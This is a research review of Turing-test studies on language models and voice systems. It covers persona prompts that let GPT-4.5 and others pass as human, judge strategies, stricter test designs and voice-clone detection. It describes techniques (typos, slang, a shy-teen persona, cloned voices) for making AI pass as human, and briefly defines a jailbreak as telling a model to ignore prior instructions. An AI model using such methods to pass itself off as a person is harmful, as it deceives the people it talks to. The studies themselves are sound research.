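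The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, and raised Llama's by 18 points. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. GPT-4o scored 21%, but it never received the persona in this study, so comparing its score with GPT-4.5's 73% overstates the progress between the two models. With the same minimal prompt, they were 15 points apart.

One could object that a model has not really passed if it needs such detailed instructions. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, including ELIZA, which consists of hand-written rules. Without a prompt, a model would fail simply because its output would identify it as an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave this way without the prompt.

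This is a good reply to the claim that the models didn't pass, but they passed with help from the prompt. The researchers, not the models, worked out that a shy young person who types casually would be convincing. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

Like Eugene Goostman's, the character also lets the machine reveal less without arousing suspicion, because judges expect short, unhelpful answers from a shy teenager. Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style cannot explain the result, because in a three-party game the machine has to seem more human than a real person, not merely avoid mistakes. This seems too quick, since a machine with the right style can beat a person who writes stiffly if the judge decides on style. Style alone can clearly win some games, as ELIZA's rudeness did, but it is less plausible that style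 alone won three quarters of them for GPT-4.5, which had to give sensible answers to whatever the judges asked.

### What the judges asked

Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk rather than asking the kinds of questions Turing had imagined, about poetry, chess and arithmetic. In 61% of games they asked about the candidate's day, job or other personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In 19% of games they asked whether the candidate was human, and in 13% they checked whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the chat window.

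The judges who did best tended to type random letters or nonsense, or to try a "jailbreak". A jailbreak is a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it was told before. Joseph Weintraub recommended typing gibberish to expose his own program in 1991, and the advice still seems good. But few judges tried either method, and those who did may have been better judges, so the data don't show that the methods work. A fairer test would assign judges at random to use them.

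Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. A language model's training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so it can produce them more easily than people often assume.

Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing the candidate's language (27%), such as a typo or a casual phrase, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many could say only that one candidate felt right. Judges were most often correct when they had noticed how a candidate handled questions, such as always asking one back, or that a candidate did not know something. One judge correctly identified a candidate as human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. Showing too much knowledge can therefore expose a modern model, whereas earlier programs failed because they had almost none.

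Students were more accurate than the online judges with every kind of question except one, so the fact that they asked more logic and mathematics questions does not explain their advantage. Age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use did not consistently predict accuracy. The result for knowledge does little to undermine Metaculus's requirement for expert judges, because participants rated their own knowledge and neither group consisted of people who study how models fail.

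### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen ran a third study to see whether more time would help the judges, with a limit of 15 minutes and no option to finish early. They recruited 205 people through Prolific, and these participants played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen tested GPT-5 instead, along with Llama 3.1 and ELIZA. Both language models used the same persona as before.

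GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed, and both would also have passed the stricter rule that Llama failed with the students, since the data rule out a win rate below 40% for either. After correction for multiple comparisons, GPT-5's lead over the human foils was only just significant (p = 0.05).

Only online participants judged the 15-minute games, although the students had been better judges in the five-minute games. In those shorter games, Llama's win rate was 45% with students as judges and 65% with online participants. It is not known how the students would have done with the extra time.

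Weak evidence also suggests that more time helps judges against some models. In the five-minute games, judges were more accurate against Llama when the game lasted longer. Llama's win rate among online participants fell from 65% with five minutes to 56% with 15, although a drop of this size could easily be chance. However, judges in the 15-minute study who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer.

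GPT-5 won 59%, while GPT-4.5 had won 76% with online participants. This gap does not show that GPT-5 is worse at imitating people, because the researchers had changed the time limit as well as the model, and they had picked the persona for GPT-4.5 and Llama. Still, GPT-5 was not obviously better, so it would be unwise to assume that each generation will do better than the last.

In the 15-minute games, each side sent a median of about 11 messages per conversation. At the same pace, a two-hour interview would give the judge nearly 90. A machine that passes as human for 11 questions may be caught over 90, particularly if the judge goes back to check earlier answers. Jones and Bergen propose tests lasting an hour or more, with expert judges, rewards for correct verdicts and practice with feedback.

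### Win rates above 50%

GPT-4.5's score of 73% is well above the 50% expected of a perfect imitator. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine should never outperform humans in such a test and that its best possible score is 50%. They conclude that if judges do worse than chance, something was wrong with the experiment.

They apply the argument to the two-party study of GPT-4, in which judges called the model human 54% of the time. It doesn't work there, because two-party judges may also call people human more than half the time. The argument has more force against the three-party result, because a real person loses every game the machine wins.

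Jones and Bergen answer that judges cannot directly measure how human a candidate is, so they compare it with their own ideas of how people and machines behave. These ideas can be wrong. A machine can then fit a judge's idea of a human better than a real person does, and some people, like the Shakespeare enthusiast at the first Loebner contest, fit it badly.

The researchers also point out that people differ from one another. If two people competed as candidates, one might win most of the time because of personality or manner, and nobody would conclude that the other was not human. The human foils in the study had to be themselves, while GPT-4.5 played a character chosen for its effect on judges. The foils might have done as well if the researchers had told them to play a shy 19-year-old too.

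Jones and Bergen's argument is more convincing. A properly run test can produce a 73% win rate if the judges share a mistaken idea of what people are like. That rate is also stronger evidence than one near 50% that the judges could not identify the human, because random guessing would almost never produce 73% over 254 games.

But Rahimov and colleagues are right that the machine was not behaving like a typical person. A judge who knew about the result could choose whichever candidate seemed less human, and would then be right 73% of the time against this model. Jones and Bergen write that a machine with a 50% win rate in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a human. GPT-4.5 did not quite meet that definition, and its advantage might disappear once people learned to suspect shy candidates who use a lot of slang.

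Every game in the study paired a person with a machine, so the results don't show how unusual GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is. Games between two humans would help to settle this. If some people regularly won 73% of their games against other people, GPT-4.5 would be comparable to an unusually convincing person. If even the most convincing people won only 60%, its win rate would be outside the human range.

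### Swapped roles and missing bonuses

Rahimov and colleagues have other complaints about the three-party study that don't depend on the 50% limit. One is that the five-minute chats were short, with a median of eight messages per conversation, compared with 14 in their own experiment. The later 15-minute study had a median of 22, which largely resolves this complaint.

The complaint about roles still stands. Everyone in Jones and Bergen's studies alternated between judge and foil and received the instructions for both at once, which Rahimov and colleagues think could confuse people. They also worry that a judge who catches a machine in one round will look for the same behaviour in the next and miss a different model. Jones and Bergen didn't tell judges whether they had been right, but judges could still have formed expectations. One round in four put a judge against ELIZA or GPT-4o with a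 minimal prompt. After a candidate as clumsy as ELIZA, GPT-4.5 may have seemed more human than it otherwise would have. Rahimov and colleagues note that judges became less accurate as they played more games, although practice should have made them more accurate. In the journal version, the number of games played had a significant effect only among the online participants.

Participants also had little reason to try hard. Jones and Bergen paid no bonus for a correct verdict and did not quiz participants to check that they understood the task. Rahimov and colleagues see ELIZA's score as a sign of this, since judges failed to identify the 60-year-old program as a machine in about a quarter of the games.

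How much this matters depends on whether the judges or the foils were careless. Careless judges push a win rate towards 50%, so they cannot account for GPT-4.5's 73%. Careless foils are a bigger problem, because a person who is there for course credit and types one-word answers makes any competent machine seem more human by comparison. This could push the machine's win rate well above 50%. The foils were convincing enough to beat both controls more than three times out of four, but a lazy foil may be able to beat ELIZA and still lose to a chatty language model.

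Rahimov and colleagues tried an inexpensive remedy. They gave each participant a single role, set a short quiz, and paid both judge and foil an extra $0.50 if the judge was right. Their judges did better, though against a much smaller model. Nobody has yet repeated Jones and Bergen's test with the same models and these incentives, so it is hard to know how much of GPT-4.5's 73% result was due to the model rather than the people it played against.

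### Judging answers without asking questions

A much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Three were language tasks: captioning an image, naming a word associated with another word and holding a conversation. The other three were vision tasks: estimating colours, detecting objects in an image and predicting where people direct their attention. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges then decided, without asking any questions, whether an answer came from a person or a machine.

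These were two-party tests of a particularly passive kind. Judges saw one answer or one finished conversation at a time and couldn't ask anything. The authors call the tests "Turing-like" for this reason. In the preprint of the study, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues' *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, they give these results for the language tasks, averaged over all the AI systems:

| Task | Human answers that judges called human | Machine answers that judges called human |
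|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 54% |
| Word associations | 58% | 53% |
| Conversations | 66% | 53% |

Judges called more than half of the machine answers human, but they called even more of the human answers human, so the machines did not clearly pass. Judges detected a difference in every task. The difference was smallest for word associations, where a single word gives a judge very little evidence.

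Judges also seem to find it much easier to spot a machine when they can compare it directly with a human, as the case for the three-party test assumes. When they read a conversation between two people, they called the speakers human 64% of the time, seven points more than the 57% for two machines. When a person and a machine talked to each other, judges called the person human 68% of the time and the machine 44%, a gap of 24 points. The machines may also have behaved differently when talking to people.

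Zhang and colleagues also gave the language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more accurately than other judges did. Jones and Bergen found no benefit from knowledge of language models, but they relied on ordinary participants' own reports of what they knew. The experts' result is therefore better evidence that informed judges would make a test harder, although these experts also could not ask questions.

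Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues first posted their preprint in 2022 and later revised it, and an earlier version also describes a live test. A judge used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, and said which was which after one, five, ten or twenty exchanges. The judges were right every time. The researchers had given the model an invented personal profile, but the model typically struggled to express human values and emotions. People who read finished conversations had found machines hard to spot. The researchers think the live judges did much better because they chose the topics and were actively trying to expose the machine.

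GPT-3.5 Turbo is far weaker than the models that later passed, so the perfect score is weak evidence about current systems. It does show that a machine can look convincing to people who read its conversations and still fail as soon as someone questions it. The 72,191 tests are therefore evidence about how often people mistake machine-written answers for human ones when they come across them, for example on a website. They don't show that 37 AI systems came close to passing an adversarial test.

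### Machines as judges

Zhang and colleagues also found that simple AI judges they had trained for the task distinguished human answers from machine answers better than people did. The answers therefore contained regular differences that most people overlooked.

General-purpose chatbots are much worse at telling people from language models, according to a Université Paris Cité study that the Hungarian news site Qubit described in *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026). Seven language models could ask each hidden partner up to ten questions before deciding whether it was a person. The partners were 20 volunteers and the same seven models, which included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, according to Inc. Russia.

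Each model played the hidden partner twice against each judge, once with a short instruction to act human and once with the detailed persona of a 21-year-old runner who played jazz trumpet and sometimes made typing mistakes. The judges identified the model as a machine in 3 of the 49 games with the short instruction and in none of the 49 with the persona. They recognised the volunteers as human in 123 of 140 games.

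The judges called almost everyone human, giving that verdict in 218 of the 238 games (about 92%). The study therefore mostly shows that these models, used in this way, were bad judges, rather than that the machines imitated people well. They did slightly worse than a judge with no information would have, because they called the machines human more often (97%) than the people (88%).

According to Inc. Russia, overly neat, structured answers had exposed the three models that were caught. The persona removed these signs and cut the average answer to 39 words, close to the volunteers' 38. Claude at first refused to impersonate a human and agreed only after the researchers explained that it was for a study.

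Qubit points out that the models in the Paris study were more than a year old by the time it appeared. Tests with human judges have not used much newer models. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games included GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, and the most recent model in any of these tests is ChatGPT 5.2, used in Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish study.

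## Text tests made harder for the machine

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games against judges who had five minutes, no money at stake and no special skill. Other researchers have removed the time limit, paid judges for correct verdicts, put everyone in the same chat or asked a machine to imitate someone the judge knows. Judges caught the machine more often in most of these tests. But the machines were usually older or much smaller than GPT-4.5, and some had poor prompts, so the stricter rules may explain only part of the difference.

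### Games without a time limit

In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026), judges could question a person and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, for as long as they liked. The judges identified the machine in 36 of 37 games.

The researchers ran the games in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each participant played once, after practising with the chat program. The judge sat in a separate room with one laptop for each candidate, and ended the game by putting a note reading "computer" on one laptop and "human" on the other. Turing said in 1952 that the judge should not be an expert on machines, so the researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments.

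They also ran the game between a man and a woman that Turing had used as his benchmark and that later tests dropped. Judges correctly told the man from the woman in 16 of 37 games, which is not significantly different from guessing. Judges were wrong in 57% of games with the man and 3% with GPT-4 Turbo, so the model also failed by Turing's own standard. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two results, but the abstract and the statistics agree that judges caught the machine 36 times.)

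Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed earlier tests. A limit puts judges under pressure, and a chatbot's long replies can leave them time for fewer questions. This is plausible, but the study's results give it little support. Game length did not predict whether the judge was right, and the four games that ended within five minutes all ended in correct verdicts. These findings don't rule out an effect of time either, because there was only one wrong verdict against the machine, too few to show whether game length mattered. The judges also decided when to stop, so the short games were probably the easy ones.

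The games between a man and a woman may be a better guide to how judges would do against a machine that is hard to detect. Extra time is little help to judges who don't know what to ask. In these games, judges took a median of 24 minutes, twice as long as in the games with GPT-4 Turbo, and still did no better than guessing.

Removing the time limit also doesn't guarantee a long game. About 90% of the games with GPT-4 Turbo ended within 23 minutes. The two-hour rules would force judges to keep going, and these games cannot show whether a judge fooled after 20 minutes would notice something in the second hour.

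The model and its prompt probably explain much of the result. Even in five-minute games, Jones and Bergen's judges caught GPT-4o 79% of the time when it had a minimal prompt. Under the Canterbury prompt, GPT-4 Turbo had to pose as a student at the university but write formally, use no more than two sentences and seldom ask a question. It also had to make frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd combination with formal language and very different from the slangy persona that worked for GPT-4.5. The prompt also included an instruction to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do by itself because the chat software controls when a reply appears. If the software added no delay, the speed of the replies alone could have exposed the machine.

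Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain why GPT-4 Turbo did worse than GPT-4o with a minimal prompt. GPT-4o won 17% of its games with student judges, and a model with that win rate would have less than a 1% chance of winning no more than one game in 37. Something at Canterbury made the machine even easier to catch, possibly the formal prompt, the practice session or the unhurried judges.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025), Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría reported ten WhatsApp games of about seven minutes each, in which judges found the machine nine times. According to Temtsin and colleagues, he concluded that ChatGPT-4 had a 0.98% probability of passing. That figure is the probability that judges who were guessing would get exactly nine out of ten right. It shows that the judges were probably not guessing, but their true accuracy could have been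 anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

### Rewards and cooperation

Rahimov and colleagues tested the same model in an easy format and a harder one, each with and without a persona prompt. Their experiment is therefore more informative than a single test, whatever its score.

In the simple test, a participant chatted with one partner for two minutes, said whether it was a human or an AI, and received $0.50 whatever the answer. In the enhanced test, the judge had five minutes with two candidates. This version also added the quiz and the bonus that the judge and foil both earned if the verdict was correct. The persona prompt contained instructions to use typos, hesitation, slang and personal anecdotes.

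These are the numbers of correct verdicts in the four conditions:

| | Simple test | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| No persona prompt | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Persona prompt | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

The enhanced test raised accuracy by 25 percentage points without the persona and 27 with it. The paper's chi-squared statistics don't match the counts, but recalculating them gives p = 0.013 and p = 0.022, so both improvements are still significant.

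The persona prompt had almost as large an effect in the opposite direction, lowering judges' accuracy by 24 points in the simple test and 22 in the enhanced test. Judges facing the persona in the enhanced test did only about as well as judges facing the bare model in the simple one. A researcher who made the test stricter but left out the persona prompt would greatly overestimate the effect of the stricter rules.

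The experiment cannot show which part of the enhanced test helped, because Rahimov and colleagues changed the time, the number of candidates, the pay and the quiz all at once. Some of the improvement should come simply from having two candidates to compare. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, gives an idea of how much. Suppose that the impression of humanness a candidate makes varies from chat to chat, following one bell curve for humans and another for machines. If the centres of the curves are *d* standard deviations apart, a judge with no leaning towards either answer is right this often:

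One candidate: P(correct) = Φ(*d*/2)

Two candidates: P(correct) = Φ(*d*/√2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 68% with one candidate implies that *d* is about 0.95, which gives an accuracy of 75% with two. Comparing two candidates would then account for about 7 of the 25 points in the games without a persona, and the time, the money, the quiz and chance would account for the other 18.

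The calculation assumes unbiased judges, and the simple test could not check for bias because the partner was always a machine. The 44% in the persona condition probably reflects some tendency among judges with a single partner to answer "human" when they weren't sure. Judges who could compare the model with a real person were right 71% of the time, so the persona did not make the model seem more human than real people.

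The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also tiny. It has about a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the version of Llama 3.1 that passed Jones and Bergen's tests has 405 billion. Even so, with a persona it beat a motivated foil in 9 of 31 games. It is unknown how much the bonus would help against a model that people find convincing.

### Humans and machines in one chat

Lewandowski and colleagues took cooperation further in *The Turing Game*, an online game launched at the Ars Electronica Festival in September 2024. Their results appear in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Two people and a bot share a chat with no time limit, and each person must work out which of the other two is the bot. The people win only if both are right, so each person is both a judge and a foil, and benefits from helping the other.

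People won 76% of the games that ended in a win or a loss. Both players had to be right to win, so two people guessing independently would win only 25%, and the average player in these games was right between 76% and 88% of the time. The 76% excludes the games in which a player gave up, about a quarter of the total. If people tended to give up when they were stumped, the figure overstates how well they did.

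One of the bots' prompts describes James, a 23-year-old economics student from Manhattan who writes short, teenager-like messages and isn't particularly polite, so a missing persona doesn't adequately explain these defeats. In a group chat, however, a bot also has to decide when to speak and whom to answer. Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that language models could not yet take part in group discussions at a human level. They were judging models available around 2024, and their conclusion may no longer hold.

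The players' success rate rose to about 80% after two or three minutes, or 15 to 20 messages, and then levelled off. The curve doesn't show that extra time is useless, because players chose when to vote, and those still talking after ten minutes may have had the hardest games.

Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put participants in a room in groups of four for three minutes, without telling them how many were machines. Everyone, including the machines, then named the participants they thought were human. The 17 people who took part were 72% accurate, but it is unclear how impressive that is. The researchers describe an answer as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else, which a guesser would manage one time in eight. But they also report accuracy against each model separately, which makes more sense if they scored each verdict individually,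 in which case a guesser would be right half the time.

The machines in these rooms were small open models with at most 20 billion parameters. Their messages were more than three times as long as the humans', which averaged 5.3 words, and they sent about 3.5 times as many messages. They also made half as many spelling mistakes. A message limit and a better prompt could remove most of these clues, so the result is weak evidence about whether group chats are inherently harder for a machine.

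### Skilled judges

Metaculus's long test requires judges who are experts on current AI, on the assumption that they will be harder to fool. The evidence from ordinary participants is mixed. In Jones and Bergen's first public test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), people who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate. In their later three-party tests, knowledge did not consistently help, and online participants became less accurate with practice. In Rahimov and colleagues' simple test with a persona, people who rated their experience with AI as advanced did worse than those who rated it intermediate, although the groups were small.

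Self-reported knowledge may be the wrong measure, since someone can use a chatbot at work every day without looking for signs that a text came from one. It would be better to measure how well people detect machines and then select the best.

Lewandowski and colleagues weighted games in the Turing Game by the players' skill. They rated each player as (wins + 11) / (losses + 11), giving little weight to games before the last 100 or so. New players start at 1, and the added 11s stop a few lucky wins from producing a very high rating. A game counts towards a bot's score only if both players are rated above 1, and it counts for more the higher their ratings are. The bot AllTalker won 25% of its games when every game counted equally but only 12% with this weighting.

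This is the clearest sign that the choice of judges matters. The same bot faced both groups, so neither the model nor the prompt can explain the difference. But there were only three bots, and some people played dozens of games, so they may have learned to recognise AllTalker rather than machines in general. Ratings and bot scores also came from the same series of games. If a win against AllTalker raised a player's rating before that game was weighted, part of the fall in the bot's score was automatic. Rating people against one set of models and then testing them against another would remove both problems.

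### Judges who only read, and machines that judge

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a judge's questions contribute by comparing judges in live conversations with judges who can't ask any. In a displaced test, people judge from the transcript of a conversation that someone else conducted. In an inverted test, a language model judges from the transcript instead.

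The live judges were right 64.8% of the time, the human readers 48.6% and GPT-4, as a judge, 36.4%. The readers, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 all called the best version of GPT-4 human more often than they called real people human.

The human readers had all the evidence that the live judges had collected, but couldn't ask their own questions to follow up on suspicions. Their accuracy was 16 points lower, which gives a rough estimate of how much asking one's own questions helps, since the readers also came from a different population. Neither chatbot use nor knowledge of language models predicted the readers' accuracy, so expertise may be of little help to someone who has to rely on another person's questions.

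GPT-4 could have scored 36.4%, worse than a coin toss, by calling almost everyone human rather than by noticing the right signs and misreading them. A judge that does this is right about as often as the transcripts come from humans, which may be well under half the time. The models in Di Maio and colleagues' rooms could speak up and ask questions, but their accuracy was 47%, against 72% for the people, because they, like the chatbots in the Paris study, called too many machines human.

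### Imitating one particular person

To pass as human, a machine only has to resemble some person. Fooling a particular person's friends should be harder, because they know how that person writes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Personal Imitation Game. The judge chats with two hidden players for up to ten minutes, then decides which is the real friend. One player is supposed to be a named friend of the judge (the target), and the other is an impersonator.

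The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three friends and no machine. The judge and the target each earned $5 if the judge was right, and the impersonator earned $10 if the judge was wrong. Judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not distinguishable from guessing. People are evidently not very good at recognising their friends from ten minutes of text, at least under these rules.

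The machine then imitated the study's lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a personality test, a description of his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024. For each reply, it searched the messages for the 50 passages closest to the current conversation and added them to the prompt. The judges were 20 of his friends, who had known him for two to 13 years.

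In ten rounds, the machine took the author's place against a friend who tried to impersonate him, and the judges chose the machine seven times. In 20 other rounds, the author played against the machine, and the judges chose him 13 times. Neither result is distinguishable from chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26). To reach significance, the machine would have needed nine wins out of ten against the friends, and the author 15 out of 20 against the machine. If the true rates were 70% and 65%, the researchers would have needed about 47 and 85 rounds, respectively, for an 80% chance of a significant result.

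Even a larger study with this design would not show that a machine can escape detection by judges who are trying hard to find it. These judges were looking for the wrong friend because they didn't know that an AI was playing, and only 6 of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected one. The author also had to keep up two chats at once when he played against the machine, which may have made him seem less like himself.

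Players also had to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose their prize for asking unrelated personal questions. The researchers made this rule because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would settle the game at once. The rule is reasonable for studying how people recognise a style, but it means the game tests very little of friends' shared knowledge. The Kurzweil-Kapor bet also excludes this knowledge.

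Some shared history came up anyway. One judge recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had gone for a bachelor party. The machine saw the same exchange but did not follow up on it. Other judges noticed that the machine exaggerated the author's habits, opening three messages with "Yo bruh" and using too many emojis.

Wellyanto and colleagues describe two related projects that suggest familiarity does help judges. In the Individual Turing Test, a person's acquaintances rank possible replies by how likely that person is to have written them. Current methods of imitation fail with these judges but do far better with strangers. In IMPersona, judges who know the target decide whether a single chat partner is human. The best system, which the researchers trained on the person's messages and gave a structured memory, passed 44% of the time.

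### Telling the design from the machine

The concern about old models applies most to the tests that machines lost by the widest margins. GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4 lost nearly every game in which judges could take more than five minutes, but neither had a persona prompt known to work, and no newer model played under the same conditions. When Jones and Bergen gave GPT-5 such a prompt, it won 59% of its 15-minute games. At least for games of that length, this makes it hard to believe Temtsin and colleagues' suggestion that their result may generalise to other language models because progress has become incremental.

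Comparisons within a single study are safer, because differences between models cannot explain the results. Rahimov and colleagues used the same model in both formats, the Turing Game's skilled and unskilled players faced the same bots, and Rathi and colleagues' readers saw conversations that had already taken place. But the size of each effect could still depend on the model. A bonus helps judges only if there is something for them to find, and there is less to find when a model makes fewer mistakes.

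The simplest useful experiment would swap the prompts between the two tests. Researchers could run both the Canterbury test and Jones and Bergen's five-minute test with each prompt, the slangy persona and the formal Canterbury one, using the same model throughout. If the model did badly with the formal prompt in both tests and well with the persona in both, the prompt would explain the poor results. If it did badly in the Canterbury test with either prompt, the cause would be the test itself. Llama 3.1 is a good candidate because its weights are public. Researchers should also test a current model to see whether the answer has changed.

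To isolate the effect of time, the researchers would have to assign game lengths at random and not let judges stop early. They could ask each judge for a provisional verdict after five minutes and a final one after an hour. Comparing the two would directly measure what the other 55 minutes added, without the bias caused by easy games ending sooner. The researchers could also vary bonuses and judges' expertise in the same games.

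Such an experiment would need to be large. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 75% with 80% power takes about 300 games, half under each condition. Testing whether the rise is 15 points smaller with a persona than without one takes about four times as many, or 1,200. If half of those games lasted an hour and the rest five minutes, the judges would spend about 650 hours on them in total, and so would the foils.

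## Voice tests

Language models have passed several typed tests, which hide a candidate's voice, but spoken conversation is harder for machines to pass in. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which take spoken input and reply in speech, and listeners usually identified each one as a machine. However, the listeners heard short recordings and could not ask questions, and the systems dated from 2024 and 2025. Companies have since released systems that handle conversation quite differently.

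### What speech adds to the task

A judge who waits ten seconds for a typed reply can't tell whether the candidate is thinking, typing slowly or running on a distant computer. Jones and Bergen could therefore hide the speed of their models behind an artificial delay. On a call, ten seconds of silence would be very strange. When Li and colleagues assembled artificial dialogues for their test, they left only 180 to 230 milliseconds between turns to make the timing sound natural. A machine that needs longer has to fill the gap as people do, with an "um" or a half-started sentence.

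People also respond while someone else is still talking. They laugh, say "mhm" to show they are following (a backchannel), or start to speak and then give way. How much of this sounds normal depends on the situation. *DuplexGen* (2026) argues that models trained only on recordings of human conversation may learn general timing without learning what people expect in a particular setting.

A speech system's stress, pitch and breathing also have to suit its words, and its voice has to suit its role. One of Li and colleagues' prompts cast the system as the speaker's mother, who then hears that her child scored only 60 in a maths exam. The system has to come up with what a mother might say, as a text model would, and also sound like a mother who is disappointed or trying to hide it.

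OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains why older voice systems struggled with this. The original ChatGPT voice mode used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a second to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. This process was slow and could lose information, presumably including the user's tone, which a transcript leaves out. Later systems processed the audio in a single model but still waited for silence before answering, so they could interrupt a user who had only paused to think.

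### Clips, recordings and live calls

Researchers test synthetic speech in three ways that are easy to confuse. In a clip test, listeners hear one voice say a sentence or two and decide whether it is real. This checks only whether the voice sounds human. In a recording test, listeners hear a finished dialogue and judge one of the speakers, so timing and content count too, but they can't choose the questions. In a live test, the judge talks to the candidate.

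Only a live test can be fully adversarial, because only a live judge can act on a suspicion. The judge might interrupt halfway through a word, ask the candidate to whisper the last sentence again, or stop talking and see what happens. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to automated tests that play fixed audio to a voice model, since the audio cannot react to the model. When they let two voice models talk to each other, each model's behaviour kept changing its partner's.

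Marketing tends to blur these differences. SquadStack, which sells voice agents, advertises that 81% of leaders in banking, finance and insurance could not tell its agent from a human caller, and calls this the classic Turing approach. The participants had listened to recorded customer calls, so even if the figure is accurate, it is little evidence of how the agent would cope with a caller trying to expose it.

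### Cloned voices in short clips

Machines do best in tests that use short recorded clips. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested clones of 220 American speakers, made with an inexpensive commercial service from ElevenLabs. The 300 listeners heard clips averaging about five seconds and correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were more accurate with longer clips and with unscripted speech, which suggests that a conversation would give them more evidence.

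Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners called voice clones human almost as often as real voices. The rates were 58% for clones and 62% for real voices in the first experiment, and 70% and 72% in the second. Listeners found ElevenLabs voices that did not copy a particular person much less convincing, calling them human 41% of the time, compared with 81% for real voices.

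Listeners judged the same 40 human recordings to be human 81% of the time when the alternatives were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when the alternatives were clones. In any test that presents one candidate at a time, the score for human speakers therefore depends partly on which machines the researchers include.

People may also be growing more suspicious in general. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 real-or-fake judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game with fakes from 138 systems. The players spotted 71% of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but recognised only 64% of the real voices, down from 73%. Such suspicion lowers human foils' scores in a two-party test but should largely cancel out in a three-party one.

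Practice and computer skills made only a modest difference. Players learned the answer after every clip, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after the fifteenth, though the less able players may have given up earlier. Players who rated their computer skills as expert scored about four points higher than the rest. Knowing the speaker may not help much either. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants correctly recognised a clone of a familiar professor's voice only 37% of the time.

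These results show that a machine can read out a sentence convincingly. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, stutters and hesitations from both the human and the cloned recordings, so that neither had obvious flaws. This was a fair way to compare the voices, but it removed some of the cues that distinguish people from machines in conversation.

### Nine systems in recorded conversations

Li and colleagues recruited 28 speakers from ten countries and regions to talk to the nine systems in a recording studio, in English or Chinese. Every system heard the same opening lines. In some conversations, the speaker opened with an opinion, for example by wondering why anyone showers in the morning. In others, a helper first gave the system a role, such as a taxi driver or a friend back from Europe, and told it not to mention its identity. For some roles, the helper also asked it to sound more human.

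The researchers added two sets of dialogues for comparison. In one, both speakers were human. In the other, which they call "pseudo-human", speech synthesisers read both sides of a script in cloned voices, with some background noise. The scripts were either lightly edited human conversations or new ones by GPT-4o, which the researchers told to add a few interjections and fillers such as "um". The collection had 1,486 dialogues, but they used most of these to train an automatic judge. The listening test used 430, of which 144 were with a speech-to-speech system, 142 were between people and 144 were pseudo-human.

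The test was an online game with points for correct answers and a public leaderboard. Players listened to five dialogues per round and decided whether the second speaker in each was a human or a machine. The game had collected 2,968 verdicts from 397 people by September 2025. The table shows how often they called each second speaker human.

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K1.5 | 31% | 11% |
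| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | not tested |
| Doubao Pro 1.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Hunyuan TurboS | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 13% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 12% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 16% |
| iFLYTEK Spark | not tested | 14% |
| Pseudo-human, Nari Dia synthesiser | 38% | not tested |
| Pseudo-human, Spark-TTS synthesiser | 26% | 37% |
| Person | 87% | 70% |

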